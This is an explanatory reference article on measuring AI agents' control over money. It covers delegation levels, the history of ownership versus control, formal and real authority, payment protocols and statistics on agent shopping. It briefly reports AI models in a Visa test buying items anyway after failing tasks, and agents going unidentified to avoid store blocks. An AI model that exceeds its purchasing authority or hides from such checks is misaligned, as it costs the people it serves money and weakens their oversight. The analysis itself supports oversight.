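# Tracking autonomous economic agency and capital controlled by AI systems

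## What it means for an AI system to act as an economic principal

Autonomous economic agency means that software makes economic decisions, such as what to buy, what price to charge, which assets to hold or how to run a company, with little or no human involvement. Much of this is decades old. Banks carry out standing orders, index funds buy whatever shares a published list contains, and advertising systems bid for space on a web page while the page loads. AI agents are newer. They are built on AI models, pursue a goal over several steps, and can take actions such as placing an order or sending a payment. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, spoke of "a bit of a turning point" for shopping by such agents, which he credited to the sudden popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's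 Dots.

Measuring how much money AI systems direct requires defining some terms first. The same purchase can look like ordinary automation or like an AI system managing its own affairs, depending on which decisions people made and which the system made.

### One household and its software

A hypothetical couple makes granola bars at home and sells them online. They give an AI shopping agent $600 a month for groceries and household goods. They keep their $180,000 in pension savings with a robo-adviser, an online service whose software picks a mix of funds based on a questionnaire and trades to keep the mix steady. Their business spends $400 a month on social media ads, which software places.

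In all these arrangements the couple is the principal, the party for whom and in whose interest someone or something else acts. Whoever acts for a principal is an agent, and in this older legal sense a human broker is an agent too. A principal delegates tasks to an agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how handing tasks to AI agents goes wrong, defines delegation as "the transfer of task execution authority". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that delegation must also assign responsibility, so that someone answers for the outcome. This difference matters when money is involved, because the couple has to pay for what the shopping agent orders, even if it orders far too much.

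An agent may put its own interests ahead of its principal's and withhold information, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but a badly specified goal can do similar damage. A system that advertises granola with the goal of maximising clicks may well buy clicks from people who will never eat it.

Formal ownership is the legal title to an asset and the legal right to decide over it. Effective control is the power actually used to decide what happens to the asset, shown by who chooses and whose choice stands. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable identities, keeps a similar line between owning an agent and delegating to it. Its example is an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. On paper the owner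 stays in charge throughout. Whether that is true in practice depends on what happens between the two times. If the couple reads the list of groceries and sends some back, their choice stands. If they have not opened the app since March, the agent is choosing what they eat. (Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the same separation in 1932, between the shareholders and the managers of large companies.)

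An AI economic principal is an AI system that in practice decides how money or assets are used, regardless of who legally owns them. This broadens the ordinary meaning of "principal", since a principal normally has interests that the agent serves. An AI economic principal need not have interests of its own; it only has to make the decisions. An AI system can also be a principal to other software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as "an entity, human or AI" that makes the first request. If a couple's shopping agent hires a price-comparison agent, it is directing that agent, even though both work for the couple.

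*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a more ambitious kind of agent, with an identity independent of any human operator and the ability to own assets and make binding agreements. The definition used here does not require ownership, because control of assets can pass to an AI system long before legal title does.

### Why anyone tracks this

People steer an economy partly by deciding where their money goes. What they buy or boycott shapes what companies make, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. In the milder of the scenarios the paper warns about, people keep significant wealth and purchasing power but lose some of this influence, as AI systems command a growing share of economic resources and make more of the decisions. Ownership records alone could miss part of this shift, because an owner can keep the title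 to an asset but stop deciding what happens to it. The paper proposes measuring, among other things, "the scale of unsupervised AI spending" and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

### What there is to count

Delegated decisions can be observed in four places, of which payments are the most visible. An agentic transaction is a purchase or payment that an AI agent starts and completes with no human acting at the moment of payment, so a shopping basket that a person approves with a tap does not qualify. The second place is assets under management, meaning money that a manager or a program invests for the money's owners.

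Trading and pricing decisions need separate treatment because they can matter even when the decider spends nothing. When software raises the price of a box of granola bars from $14 to $15, no money leaves the business, but customers pay a dollar more per box. The last category is legal entities, which are companies and other bodies that software might operate. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses one proposed form, the "A-corp", a company that AI would run and people would own.

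These quantities cannot be added into one total, because payments are a flow, an amount per period, while assets under management are a stock, an amount at one date. The couple's shopping agent and advertising software together spend $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, and the robo-adviser manages $180,000 today, but the sum of $12,000 and $180,000 would be meaningless. *ClawCoin* (2026), a design for a currency that AI agents would use among themselves, links flow and stock in the simplest way by setting an agent's next balance equal to its present balance plus revenue minus operating cost. An agent that starts the week with $50, earns $30 and spends $20 ends it with $60. Its payments in and out total $50, but its wealth has grown by only $10. Two wallets that pass the same $50 back and forth all day could record a very large volume of payments while holding only $50 between them.

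Measurements by count and by value can differ just as widely. Suppose that in one month the shopping agent makes 30 purchases, the robo-adviser sells $3,000 of shares and buys $3,000 of bonds, and the advertising software shows the couple's ad 80,000 times. Advertising then accounts for more than 99.9% of the software's actions but the smallest share of their value.

Counts of agents are weaker still. ERC-8004, a registry for AI agents on public blockchains, gathered more than 170,000 entries in its first few months. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) checked entries on three blockchains and found that only 3% to 15%, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file with at least one declared service, so most gave no sign of an agent that anyone could use.

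### Four levels of delegation

Software that makes a payment may have decided a lot about it or very little. The scale below, created for this reference, grades how much people leave the software to decide about the money.

- Level 1: the software carries out a fixed rule.
- Level 2: the software optimises a goal within human limits, such as the most clicks for $400.
- Level 3: the software chooses what to do under a general instruction, such as keeping the kitchen stocked.
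- Level 4: the software holds and reuses funds, with no human deciding or reviewing.

An AI system at level 4 is clearly an economic principal. A system at level 3 may be one in practice if nobody reviews its purchases.

An autonomy level describes an arrangement between people and software. The same AI model can fill a shopping basket for a person to approve in one setup and place the order without asking in another. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and some evidence suggests that people give agents less autonomy than they could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by the company's coding agent nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took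 as a sign that better models were only part of the cause and that existing models could handle more independence than users allowed them.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The five levels of Feng and colleagues describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

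The two scales disagree most about simple software such as a standing order. Once the order is running, the customer can read the statement and cancel, which is close to the observer's position at the top of their scale. Here it sits at the bottom because it leaves nothing to decide. The difference follows from their distinction between autonomy, which is operating without the user, and agency, which is the capacity to form and carry out an intention. As an example of high autonomy with little agency, they describe an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. The four levels here track something closer to agency, and only over money.

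*Agentic commerce under the hood*, from the payments company Stripe, sets out a scale that covers only shopping. At its first level, the agent fills in the forms for a product the buyer has named. At the fourth, the buyer gives the agent a budget, which corresponds to level 3 on this report's scale. At the fifth, the agent buys goods without being asked. Payments Dive reported that Stripe's founders gave the example of a child's back-to-school supplies. Even that would normally stay at level 3 on this report's scale, because the parents' money pays for the supplies and the parents see the parcel and can send it back. In spring 2026, Stripe's staff placed most consumer use at the first two levels of Stripe's scale, with some business software reaching the third and fourth.

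### Why old software belongs in the picture

Standing orders and index funds are not AI in the present sense, but any account of delegated money that left them out would miss most of the money. Index funds alone hold trillions of dollars. Two terms cover these older arrangements without any claim about intelligence. Machine-allocated spending is money for which software chooses the recipient, amount or timing within a budget set by people. Rule-managed assets are investments bought and sold by a published or programmed rule rather than by case-by-case human judgement.

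The older software is also the baseline for judging what AI agents add. Roberts describes a Mastercard demonstration in which the owner of a small snack business gives an agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign, and the agent buys advertising space, images, music and a script. If the granola couple moved its own $400 to such an agent, spending by AI agents would rise by $400, but total machine-allocated spending would not rise by that amount, because software was already placing the couple's ads. The arrangement would move from level 2 to level 3, and the software would be allowed to buy more kinds of things. A statistic that began with the arrival of AI agents would record this shift as growth from zero.

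Overcounting is just as easy. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes that a firm can use AI tools without delegating any economic agency that matters. For example, a couple who ask a chatbot for a slogan and then place the ad themselves have delegated no spending.

### Six cases, coded

The table applies the scale to six common or much-discussed arrangements. The last column gives the coding that a reasonable critic might prefer.

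| Case | What people fix | What the software chooses | Level | Rival coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order for rent | Recipient, amount, date | Nothing | 1 | None |
| Index fund | The index and its rules | Almost nothing | 1 | Human judgement, outside the scale |
| Programmatic ad campaign | Goal, budget, audience | Which ad space to bid for, and how much to bid | 2 | 3 |
| Repricing tool | Goal, lowest and highest price | The price at each moment | 2 | 1 |
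| Shopping agent with a budget | Budget, general instruction | Goods, seller, timing | 3 | 2 or 1 |
| Wallet that an agent refills from its earnings | Starting sum, original goal | What work to take, what to buy | 4 | 3 |

The standing order is the only clear case. An index fund follows a rule, but people write the rule, committees at some index providers pick the index's members, and staff at the fund company decide how to trade. A critic could say that the investor has delegated to a committee and that software only carries out its decisions. The index fund is coded 1 because nobody judges each purchase on its merits.

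Programmatic advertising is the automated buying of ad space, usually by auction and one viewing at a time. Ordinary programmatic advertising is at level 2, but it moves to level 3 when the software also decides what the campaign will consist of, as in the Mastercard demonstration. Repricing tools change a seller's prices as rivals' prices or demand change. Some follow a fixed rule, such as "Undercut the cheapest rival by one cent, but never go below $8", and are at level 1. Others experiment with prices to find the most profitable one, and are at level 2. An outsider who sees only the prices may not be able to tell which kind of tool set them.

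The shopping agent's level depends on its limits and on how its purchases are approved. Stripe offers payment tokens that can restrict an agent to one seller, one period and one amount. An agent restricted this way has little left to choose, so the purchase drops to level 2 or even 1. Requiring approval of every basket also lowers the level, provided that users consider what they are approving. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. A couple who tap "yes" forty times without reading still have a veto but don't use it, so a record of their taps would overstate their control.

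The self-refilling wallet is the hardest case, and the idea of an AI economic principal depends most on it. The forum post *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical engineer who builds a coding agent, gives it $50 and walks away. The agent takes freelance programming jobs and pays its earnings into a cryptocurrency wallet. If it spends those earnings on its own running costs and the engineer never checks on it, it is at level 4, even if it is slowly running out of money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for an agent that funds itself, requiring that expected revenue at least cover the cost of model calls, tools, cloud hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts.

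Small changes to the set-up lower the level. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) explains that whoever holds a standard wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises payments, has sole control of the money. It recommends giving agents limited authority, with spending caps, lists of permitted recipients, emergency revocation and human approval above a threshold. A wallet is at level 3 if a person sets those limits and reviews the payments, or if a developer shares the wallet with the agent, monitors it and can empty it.

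A further objection is that somebody can nearly always shut the system down. Qu and colleagues concede that shutting down the machine on which a self-funding agent runs can disable the agent whatever its balance. The reply is that effective control means power actually used. An off-switch that nobody uses or thinks about has no effect on day-to-day decisions, though it would be decisive if somebody pressed it. Two coders could therefore reasonably score the same wallet differently, one giving it a 3 and the other a 4.

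It is also unclear how many real cases exist, or whether companies will want any. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that agents that spend for companies will need their own money. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026) still describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Anthropic, which had its Claude model rate the autonomy of nearly a million agent actions, randomly sampled from its customers' traffic, on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7, among the highest scores in the sample. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were executed, or whether a person later reviewed them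 outside its view.

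## How owners can keep title and lose control

Outsiders who study large companies also struggle to tell who makes the final decisions. Economists have worked on this problem for almost a century, though they have studied control by managers rather than by software.

### Who controlled the largest US companies in 1929

*The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) sorted the 200 largest US railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who controlled them at the end of 1929. These companies held nearly half the assets of all US companies outside finance. Means, an economist, and the lawyer Adolf Berle brought the results to a wider public in their 1932 book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*.

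People who talk of "owning" a business usually mean both having an interest in it and having power over it. Means separated the two with the case of a child who owns a business that a guardian controls. The child gets the benefit and the guardian makes the decisions. In a company, most of the important powers work through the board of directors, so Means looked for whoever had the actual power to choose a majority of the board. He distinguished five types of control:

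- Private ownership: a small group holds about 80% of the shares or more. Henry Ford and his family held all of the Ford Motor Company.
- Majority control: a small group holds more than half.
- Control through a legal device: a group that put up little of the money commands the votes, for example through a chain of holding companies.
- Minority control: a holder with a large block, usually 20% or more, can attract enough votes from small shareholders to win elections.
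- Management control: no shareholder is big enough to dominate, and the managers in effect pick the directors.

A chain of holding companies lets a group control large assets with a small investment. A group that owns 51% of one company, which in turn owns 51% of a second, controls the second company with an effective stake of about 26%, and each further link roughly halves the stake again. The Van Sweringen brothers used such a chain, along with bonds and non-voting shares, to control eight major railroads with over $2 billion in assets, having invested less than $20 million.

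Managers can control a company without such arrangements when its shares are widely held. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34% of its shares, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. A shareholder who disliked the directors could stay at home, attend the annual meeting and be outvoted, or sign a proxy form that gave the vote to a committee the managers had chosen. The managers could therefore keep choosing their own successors.

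| Type of control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority | 23% | 14% |
| Majority | 5% | 2% |
| Private ownership | 6% | 4% |
| In receivership | 1% | Negligible |

These figures describe ultimate control. If managers controlled one railroad, and that railroad dominated another through a minority stake, Means counted both as under management control. He had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies. For the rest he relied on newspaper reports and what he called "street knowledge", and he admitted that many of the percentages rested on "careful guesses".

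Minority control was especially hard to distinguish from management control. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana and had dominated it for years when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused. In early 1929 both sides campaigned for shareholders' votes, and four days before the election both reportedly claimed a majority. Rockefeller won with 59% of all the votes. While the two men had agreed, nobody could have told which of them was in charge. If Stewart had won, Means would have classified the company as management-controlled, although its shareholders would have been the same.

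### What later research changed

Berle and Means's picture fits the United States better than it fits rich economies in general. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) traced the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. It counted a company as widely held if nobody controlled more than 20% of its votes, directly or through a chain of other companies. Only 36% of the companies were widely held, while families controlled 30% and states 18%. In the United States, however, 16 of the 20 were widely held, and in Britain all 20 were.

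The cut-off matters a lot here too. Lowering it to 10% reduced the widely held share from 36% to 24%. At the higher cut-off, La Porta and colleagues had to count the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold as widely held, even though its founder, Peter Munk, was its chairman and chief executive and evidently controlled it. Munk had 79.7% of the votes but only 7.3% of the capital in a holding company that owned 16.3% of Barrick, so his financial interest in Barrick through this route was about 1.2%.

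The Shapley-Shubik index measures a shareholder's power by how often their votes would turn a losing side into a winning one, rather than by the size of their stake alone. If three shareholders hold 45%, 45% and 10%, any two can outvote the third, so all three have the same score. *Corporate Control around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2016) applies the index to more than 40,000 listed companies in 127 countries.

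Economists also questioned whether losing control was much of a problem for the owners. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, set out to explain why people keep buying shares in companies whose managers do not do all they can for shareholders. Their explanation relies on agency costs, which have three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), and the residual loss from decisions that still differ from those best for the principal. Suppose that each month the granola couple spend $15 worth of time checking what their shopping agent orders, the agent's supplier spends $2 on a refund guarantee, and the couple still lose $20 on food they did not want. The agency cost is $37, so if doing their own shopping would take $90 worth of time, they are better off keeping the agent.

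This assessment covers only the two parties. *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004) points out that Berle and Means also worried about a class of professional managers insulated from the public as well as from shareholders. An arrangement that suits every owner can still leave the rest of society with less say.

Shareholder votes later began to concentrate again. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, held an average of 5.2% of each company in the S&P 500 index in 1998 and 20.5% in 2017. Because many other shareholders do not vote, the three cast about 25% of the votes in 2018, and would cast about 41% within two decades if past trends continued. *The Future of Corporate Governance Part I* (Coates, 2019) calls the wider trend the "problem of twelve", the prospect that about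 a dozen people will have practical power over most US public companies.

Coates fears what these fund managers could do with so much power. Bebchuk and Hirst fear that they will hardly use it, because they have little to gain from challenging company executives. Figures on shareholdings cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how the managers will behave. Some of the votes may yet go back to investors. Vanguard (2026) reports that more than half a million of its investors now choose a voting policy for their share of its funds.

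### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can keep the right to decide, called formal authority, while another makes the decisions and so has real authority.

In the model, an owner hires a delegate to find a project. The possible projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. The owner learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and the delegate does so with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

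- If the owner is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the delegate proposes.
- If only the delegate is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because on average it beats doing nothing.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The delegate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. The owner could overrule him at any time, but she approves his choice because she knows less than he does and might pick something worse.

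How much the owner loses this way depends on how closely her preferences match the delegate's. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence, written here as *a*. It is the share of her best possible payoff that she can expect when the delegate gets his first choice. If her best payoff is 1, she can expect E + (1 − E)ea, before subtracting anything for her effort. The table compares an attentive owner with a distracted one who has a better-informed delegate.

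| | Attentive owner | Distracted owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the owner is informed (E) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the delegate is informed (e) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Owner decides | 80% | 10% |
| Delegate decides | 10% | 85.5% |
| Nothing happens | 10% | 4.5% |
| Owner's payoff if *a* = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Owner's payoff if *a* = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

When congruence is high, the owner's payoff barely changes as the delegate goes from making 10% of the decisions to making 85.5%, so good results do not show who is in control. Who is in control makes a noticeable difference only when congruence falls. A shopping agent might suit the couple's tastes for two years, until its supplier starts taking commission from a grocer. The couple will lose little if they still read the orders, but if they stopped long ago, they may lose a lot before they notice.

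The model also explains why a sensible owner stops looking into decisions, since looking is worth less when the delegate is better informed. An informed owner gets a payoff of 1 and an uninformed one can expect *ea*, so looking into a decision is worth 1 − *ea*. With *a* at 0.9, this is 0.55 if the delegate is informed half the time (*e* = 0.5), but only 0.145 if he is informed 95% of the time.

Owners have less time to check a delegate's work when they have many delegates or when a decision is urgent. If several owners share the profit, each may leave the checking to the others. Owners may also deliberately check less, because a human delegate works harder at finding projects when he expects his choice to stand. Aghion and Tirole show that an organisation therefore benefits from giving its bosses somewhat more people than they can properly supervise.

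### When the delegate is software

An early case comes from shareholder voting. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan's asset-management arm is dropping the outside firms that advised it on how to vote at US companies. An in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, will analyse data for more than 3,000 annual meetings and recommend votes to the bank's portfolio managers.

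Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations cope with the separation of ownership and control by having some people propose and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them. At JPMorgan, the platform makes proposals and people keep the power to approve them. Studying 3,000 meetings for half an hour each would take 1,500 hours. A large team could do that, but the platform is meant to save such work. How much real control the managers have depends on how many recommendations they look into. This gap between formal and real authority also existed with human advisers, though AI may widen it.

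Speed is one reason owners might lose control while keeping title. If software acts in milliseconds, people can only review its decisions afterwards. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement between people, in which a superior can reverse a decision later, but because doing so is costly, does it only when the stakes are high enough. If software buys a couple's groceries and returning a wrong item costs them $10 in time and postage, they will keep any wrong item worth less than that. A single $9 mistake hardly matters, but forty in a year add up to $360 of groceries that nobody in the house chose.

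The volume and opacity of decisions make this worse. The model distinguishes hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. An agent that switches to a cheaper supplier of oats can show the couple both prices, and they can check them. An agent that buys extra figs because it predicts a rush on fig bars can show them only its prediction, which is much softer information. It may also write a fluent explanation, but that helps only if the couple can check it.

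Managers have salaries and careers, and the law can punish them for looting the company. None of this applies to software, so a bonus or the threat of a lawsuit will not improve its behaviour, but it also has no use for perks such as a corporate jet. The conflict of interest is often with the company that supplies the software, which may earn more when the software chooses a particular grocer. Pay and legal duties can still influence that company and its staff.

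AI agents differ most sharply from managers in that one model can act for a great many owners. If 100,000 households use shopping agents built on the same model, each household keeps its own money and the right to overrule its agent. Yet a single update to the model could change what all of them buy, which no human shopper could do. Index funds similarly concentrate the votes of many small owners in the hands of a few decision-makers. Each household also has little reason to spend time investigating a fault, because most of the benefit would go to the others.

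There is a good case that software is nevertheless easier to control than a human delegate. It can log every action, and its owner can test it before trusting it with money. A spending limit built into the payment system is harder to get around by persuasion than an executive's budget. Removing Colonel Stewart took eminent lawyers, expensive letters to shareholders and a campaign of about two months, whereas the couple can quickly cancel a payment token. Close checking can discourage a human delegate from searching hard, which is one reason to leave that delegate alone. This reason largely disappears with software, because how hard it searches depends on its instructions and computing budget.

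These advantages are real, but they make control easier without ensuring that anyone exercises it. In the example above, the better delegate cut the value of looking into a decision from 0.55 to 0.145, or by about three-quarters. The effort of looking would have to fall by about as much to keep the owner as attentive as before. That seems plausible for 30 grocery orders a month, but not for 80,000 ad placements unless other software does the checking. The couple would then need to know how good the checker is, and a checker built on the same model as the agent may well miss the same mistakes.

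Switching software off is practical only while someone still knows how to do its job. A business that let its only bookkeeper go three years ago can cancel its accounting agent in seconds, but it will then have no one to keep its accounts.

### Five tests of effective control

The ownership studies and the model suggest five questions to ask of any arrangement in which software handles money.

1. How often do people override it?
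2. How fast can they revoke its authority?
3. Could they judge its decisions if they looked?
4. What would it cost them to leave?
5. Who receives the profit?

Overrides are the easiest of these to count and probably the easiest to misread. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but correcting for self-censorship, since people stop proposing what they know will be rejected. Software that learns from rejected baskets can do the same. If the couple sent back olives five times and the agent stopped ordering them, the overrides ended because the agent now follows the couple's wishes.

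A low override rate can also hide a loss of control. Suppose *a* is the chance that owner and delegate prefer the same project. The owner then overrules the delegate when both are informed and they disagree, which happens with probability Ee(1 − a). For the attentive owner with *a* at 0.9, this is 4% of decisions. For the distracted owner with *a* at 0.5, it is 4.75%. The rates are almost the same, although one delegate decides 10% of the time and the other 85.5%. An override count is of little use without a count of the decisions that somebody actually examined. Even then, some approvals will come from people who knew of a better option but didn't object because the matter was small, which is different from rubber-stamping.

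A company can test its reviewers' judgement by planting bad proposals among the real ones. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten resembles the attentive owner, while a reviewer who catches only one resembles the distracted owner. The company can then tell reviewers to take their time and repeat the test, which helps show whether they missed errors through inattention or inability. More time or fewer cases can fix inattention. If reviewers still miss the errors, their approval adds little, even when they review conscientiously.

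The useful measure of revocation is how much money the software can spend between when someone notices a problem and when it stops. Advertising software that spends $400 a month can waste about $13 during a day's delay. A trading agent with permission to use $50,000 could commit all of it before anyone manages to log in and stop it. Companies can time the delay in a drill, which is safer than relying on the manual. They should also check whether stopping the software recovers any money, because cancelling its permission does not reverse payments already made.

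Leaving a supplier means moving records, reconnecting other systems, relearning old skills and losing sales in the meantime. If new pricing software would cost the couple $1,200 to set up and their current software loses them $50 a month, switching takes two years to pay for itself. They may reasonably stay even though they know exactly what is wrong. When leaving is difficult or expensive, a supplier can let its service get much worse before customers go. Moving to another company's agent may also change less than it seems to if both agents run on the same model.

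Profit is the least direct evidence of control. The child in Means's example receives all the profit and decides nothing, while Munk controlled Barrick with an interest of about 1.2% through his holding company. Tracing who profits can still help show whose interests the decisions serve, and Aghion and Tirole propose looking back at past decisions to see whom they benefited. If the couple's agent keeps buying from a more expensive grocer that pays commission to the agent's supplier, the supplier's interests are probably shaping the choice. If the self-refilling wallet's earnings go only to its running costs, and nobody ever takes money out or decides to leave it in, the engineer who set it up has neither the benefit of ownership nor control.

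## Counting purchases that AI agents make from merchants

Retail purchases by AI agents are hard to count, though they should be easier to count than other delegated decisions because a bank records every card payment. A card record shows who paid whom, when and how much, but usually not who picked the goods or filled in the form. Two widely quoted estimates of AI agents' share of online orders in 2026 differ by a factor of about 25.

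### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the granola couple ask their shopping agent for a food processor that costs no more than $220 and arrives by Friday.

1. The couple give the instruction. The company that runs the agent can log it, but the stores know nothing yet. Mastercard, in a report covered by The Paypers, calls the scope of such an authorisation "payment intent" and expects others to be able to verify it before the purchase.
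2. The agent searches. It reads product listings and store pages, which the stores register as visits.
3. The agent proves its authority. Under newer payment schemes it presents a digitally signed statement of whom it acts for or what it may buy. The store or bank can check the signature without trusting the agent.
4. The agent receives a card token, a substitute for the card number that can carry limits on its use.
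5. The agent checks out. The store's payment processor asks the couple's bank, through the card network, to approve a payment of $209.
6. If something goes wrong, the couple dispute the payment.

The last step is the least settled, because the usual fraud rules fit badly when an agent buys a blender by mistake and no thief has used the card. 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Next Web, describes three companies' approaches. Best Buy's terms disclaim responsibility for agents' errors, American Express plans to cover mistaken charges by registered agents, and JPMorgan Chase bars outside agents from acting for its customers. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power Agentic Commerce*, Mastercard's executives named dispute rights as one reason agents will rely on cards.

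Mistaken purchases could be common enough to affect the count. 凤凰网 also reports that Visa gave 15 shopping tasks to 22 AI models, without real payments. The models failed in 42.8% of runs, and in 54% of those failures, or about 23% of all runs, they decided to buy something anyway. Counting purchases after returns rather than at checkout would exclude mistaken purchases that buyers send back.

### What each scheme records

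The main payment schemes leave their marks in different places.

| Scheme | What the agent presents | Who can tell that an agent was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | An order through a checkout that the store opens to agents, with a payment token | The store and its payment processor |
| Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2 (Google) | Signed statements called mandates | The store, the card network and the bank |
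| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | A signature on each request to the store's website | The store |
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | The credentials of a registered agent, with a token | The card network, and the bank if the network passes the mark on |

AP2's design includes the most useful mark for a statistician. In the version Google first published in 2025, one of the mandates sent to the card network and the bank shows that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present. The other marks identify an agent but may not show whether a person approved the basket. That matters for counting purchases through ChatGPT's checkout, which had a confirmation step for each order when it launched in 2025.

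Sign-ups to these schemes are a poor guide to their use because they only make purchases possible. Mastercard (2025) planned to enable every US cardholder for Agent Pay by that year's holiday season, which would have made all those cards ready for agents even if no agent bought anything. Walmart's payments company OnePay also made agent purchases possible when it adopted AP2 in December 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Agentic commerce Trends & Statistics*.

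### Agents that use ordinary web pages

Many agents use none of these schemes. They fill a basket on the store's website, enter the address and card details, and place the order. The store then sends the bank the same message it would send for a human customer. Webscale (2026), a newsletter for online retailers, notes that agents now arrive inside the shopper's own logged-in browser session, so even the store may be unable to tell the agent from the shopper.

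The fraud-prevention company Forter looks for agents across its network of merchants. Its *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026), which covers Black Friday and Cyber Monday, reports that 80% of agents' orders in the week of 23 November went through stores' ordinary pages and 20% through a commerce protocol. In the last week of data, Meta's Muse placed 53% of agents' orders and Grok placed 19%. Both use ordinary pages. ChatGPT's protocol checkout accounted for 18%.

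In early September the proportions were almost the reverse, with 15% of agents' orders going through ordinary pages. Agents' total orders grew about 16-fold over the next three months. These figures imply that protocol orders grew roughly fourfold and orders through ordinary pages roughly 85-fold. A card network that counted only protocol orders would have missed most of the growth.

Agents also have a reason not to identify themselves, since stores may block them. 凤凰网 cites a Human Forward test of 200 websites, in which about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let AI assistants complete a purchase. Amazon has blocked Muse from its store. An agent that signs its requests is easy to recognise and therefore easy to block. Visa and Mastercard can offer better payment terms to agents that identify themselves, but as long as stores block agents, many purchases will probably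 not be marked as made by agents.

### Four measures that headlines confuse

The couple could use AI to buy the food processor in four ways, and each belongs to a different statistic.

- They click a link in a chatbot's answer and buy it themselves. This is a visit referred by AI.
- They ask a chatbot which model is quietest, then buy it a week later in their usual online shop. This is a sale influenced by AI.
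- An agent fills the basket and enters their details, and they tap "buy". The agent has filled in the order, but a person has approved it.
- An agent buys it while they are asleep. Only this is an agentic transaction in the strict sense.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) uses the first measure. It reports that visits to US retail sites from AI sources, counted when a consumer clicked on a link, rose 91% in a year. These visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase. This difference does not show that AI persuaded anyone to buy, because people who arrive from a chatbot may have already compared products. The measure excludes purchases that an agent makes without anyone clicking a link.

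"AI traffic" also includes visits by the agents themselves. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a fourfold monthly rise in visits by shopping agents to stores on one e-commerce platform. Many such visits are only research. The security company HUMAN Security found that 86.6% of AI agents' traffic in August 2025 went to product and search pages.

Salesforce's forecast of $75.8 billion is for sales that AI influences. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) describes it as the part of an expected $357 billion in global Cyber Week spending that AI would drive, or about 21%. That wording is stronger than a year earlier, when Salesforce expected AI agents to "influence" $73 billion. The headline in The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) also uses the phrase "AI-driven sales". The earlier $73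 billion was about 22% of the $336.6 billion that shoppers eventually spent in that year's Cyber Week. AI's share in Salesforce's figures therefore hardly changed in a year when Forter saw agents' orders multiply, so the forecast does not measure purchases by agents.

Surveys also show that far more consumers take shopping advice from AI than would let it spend their money. In a survey reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. In an Accenture survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*).

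### How much agents bought in late 2026

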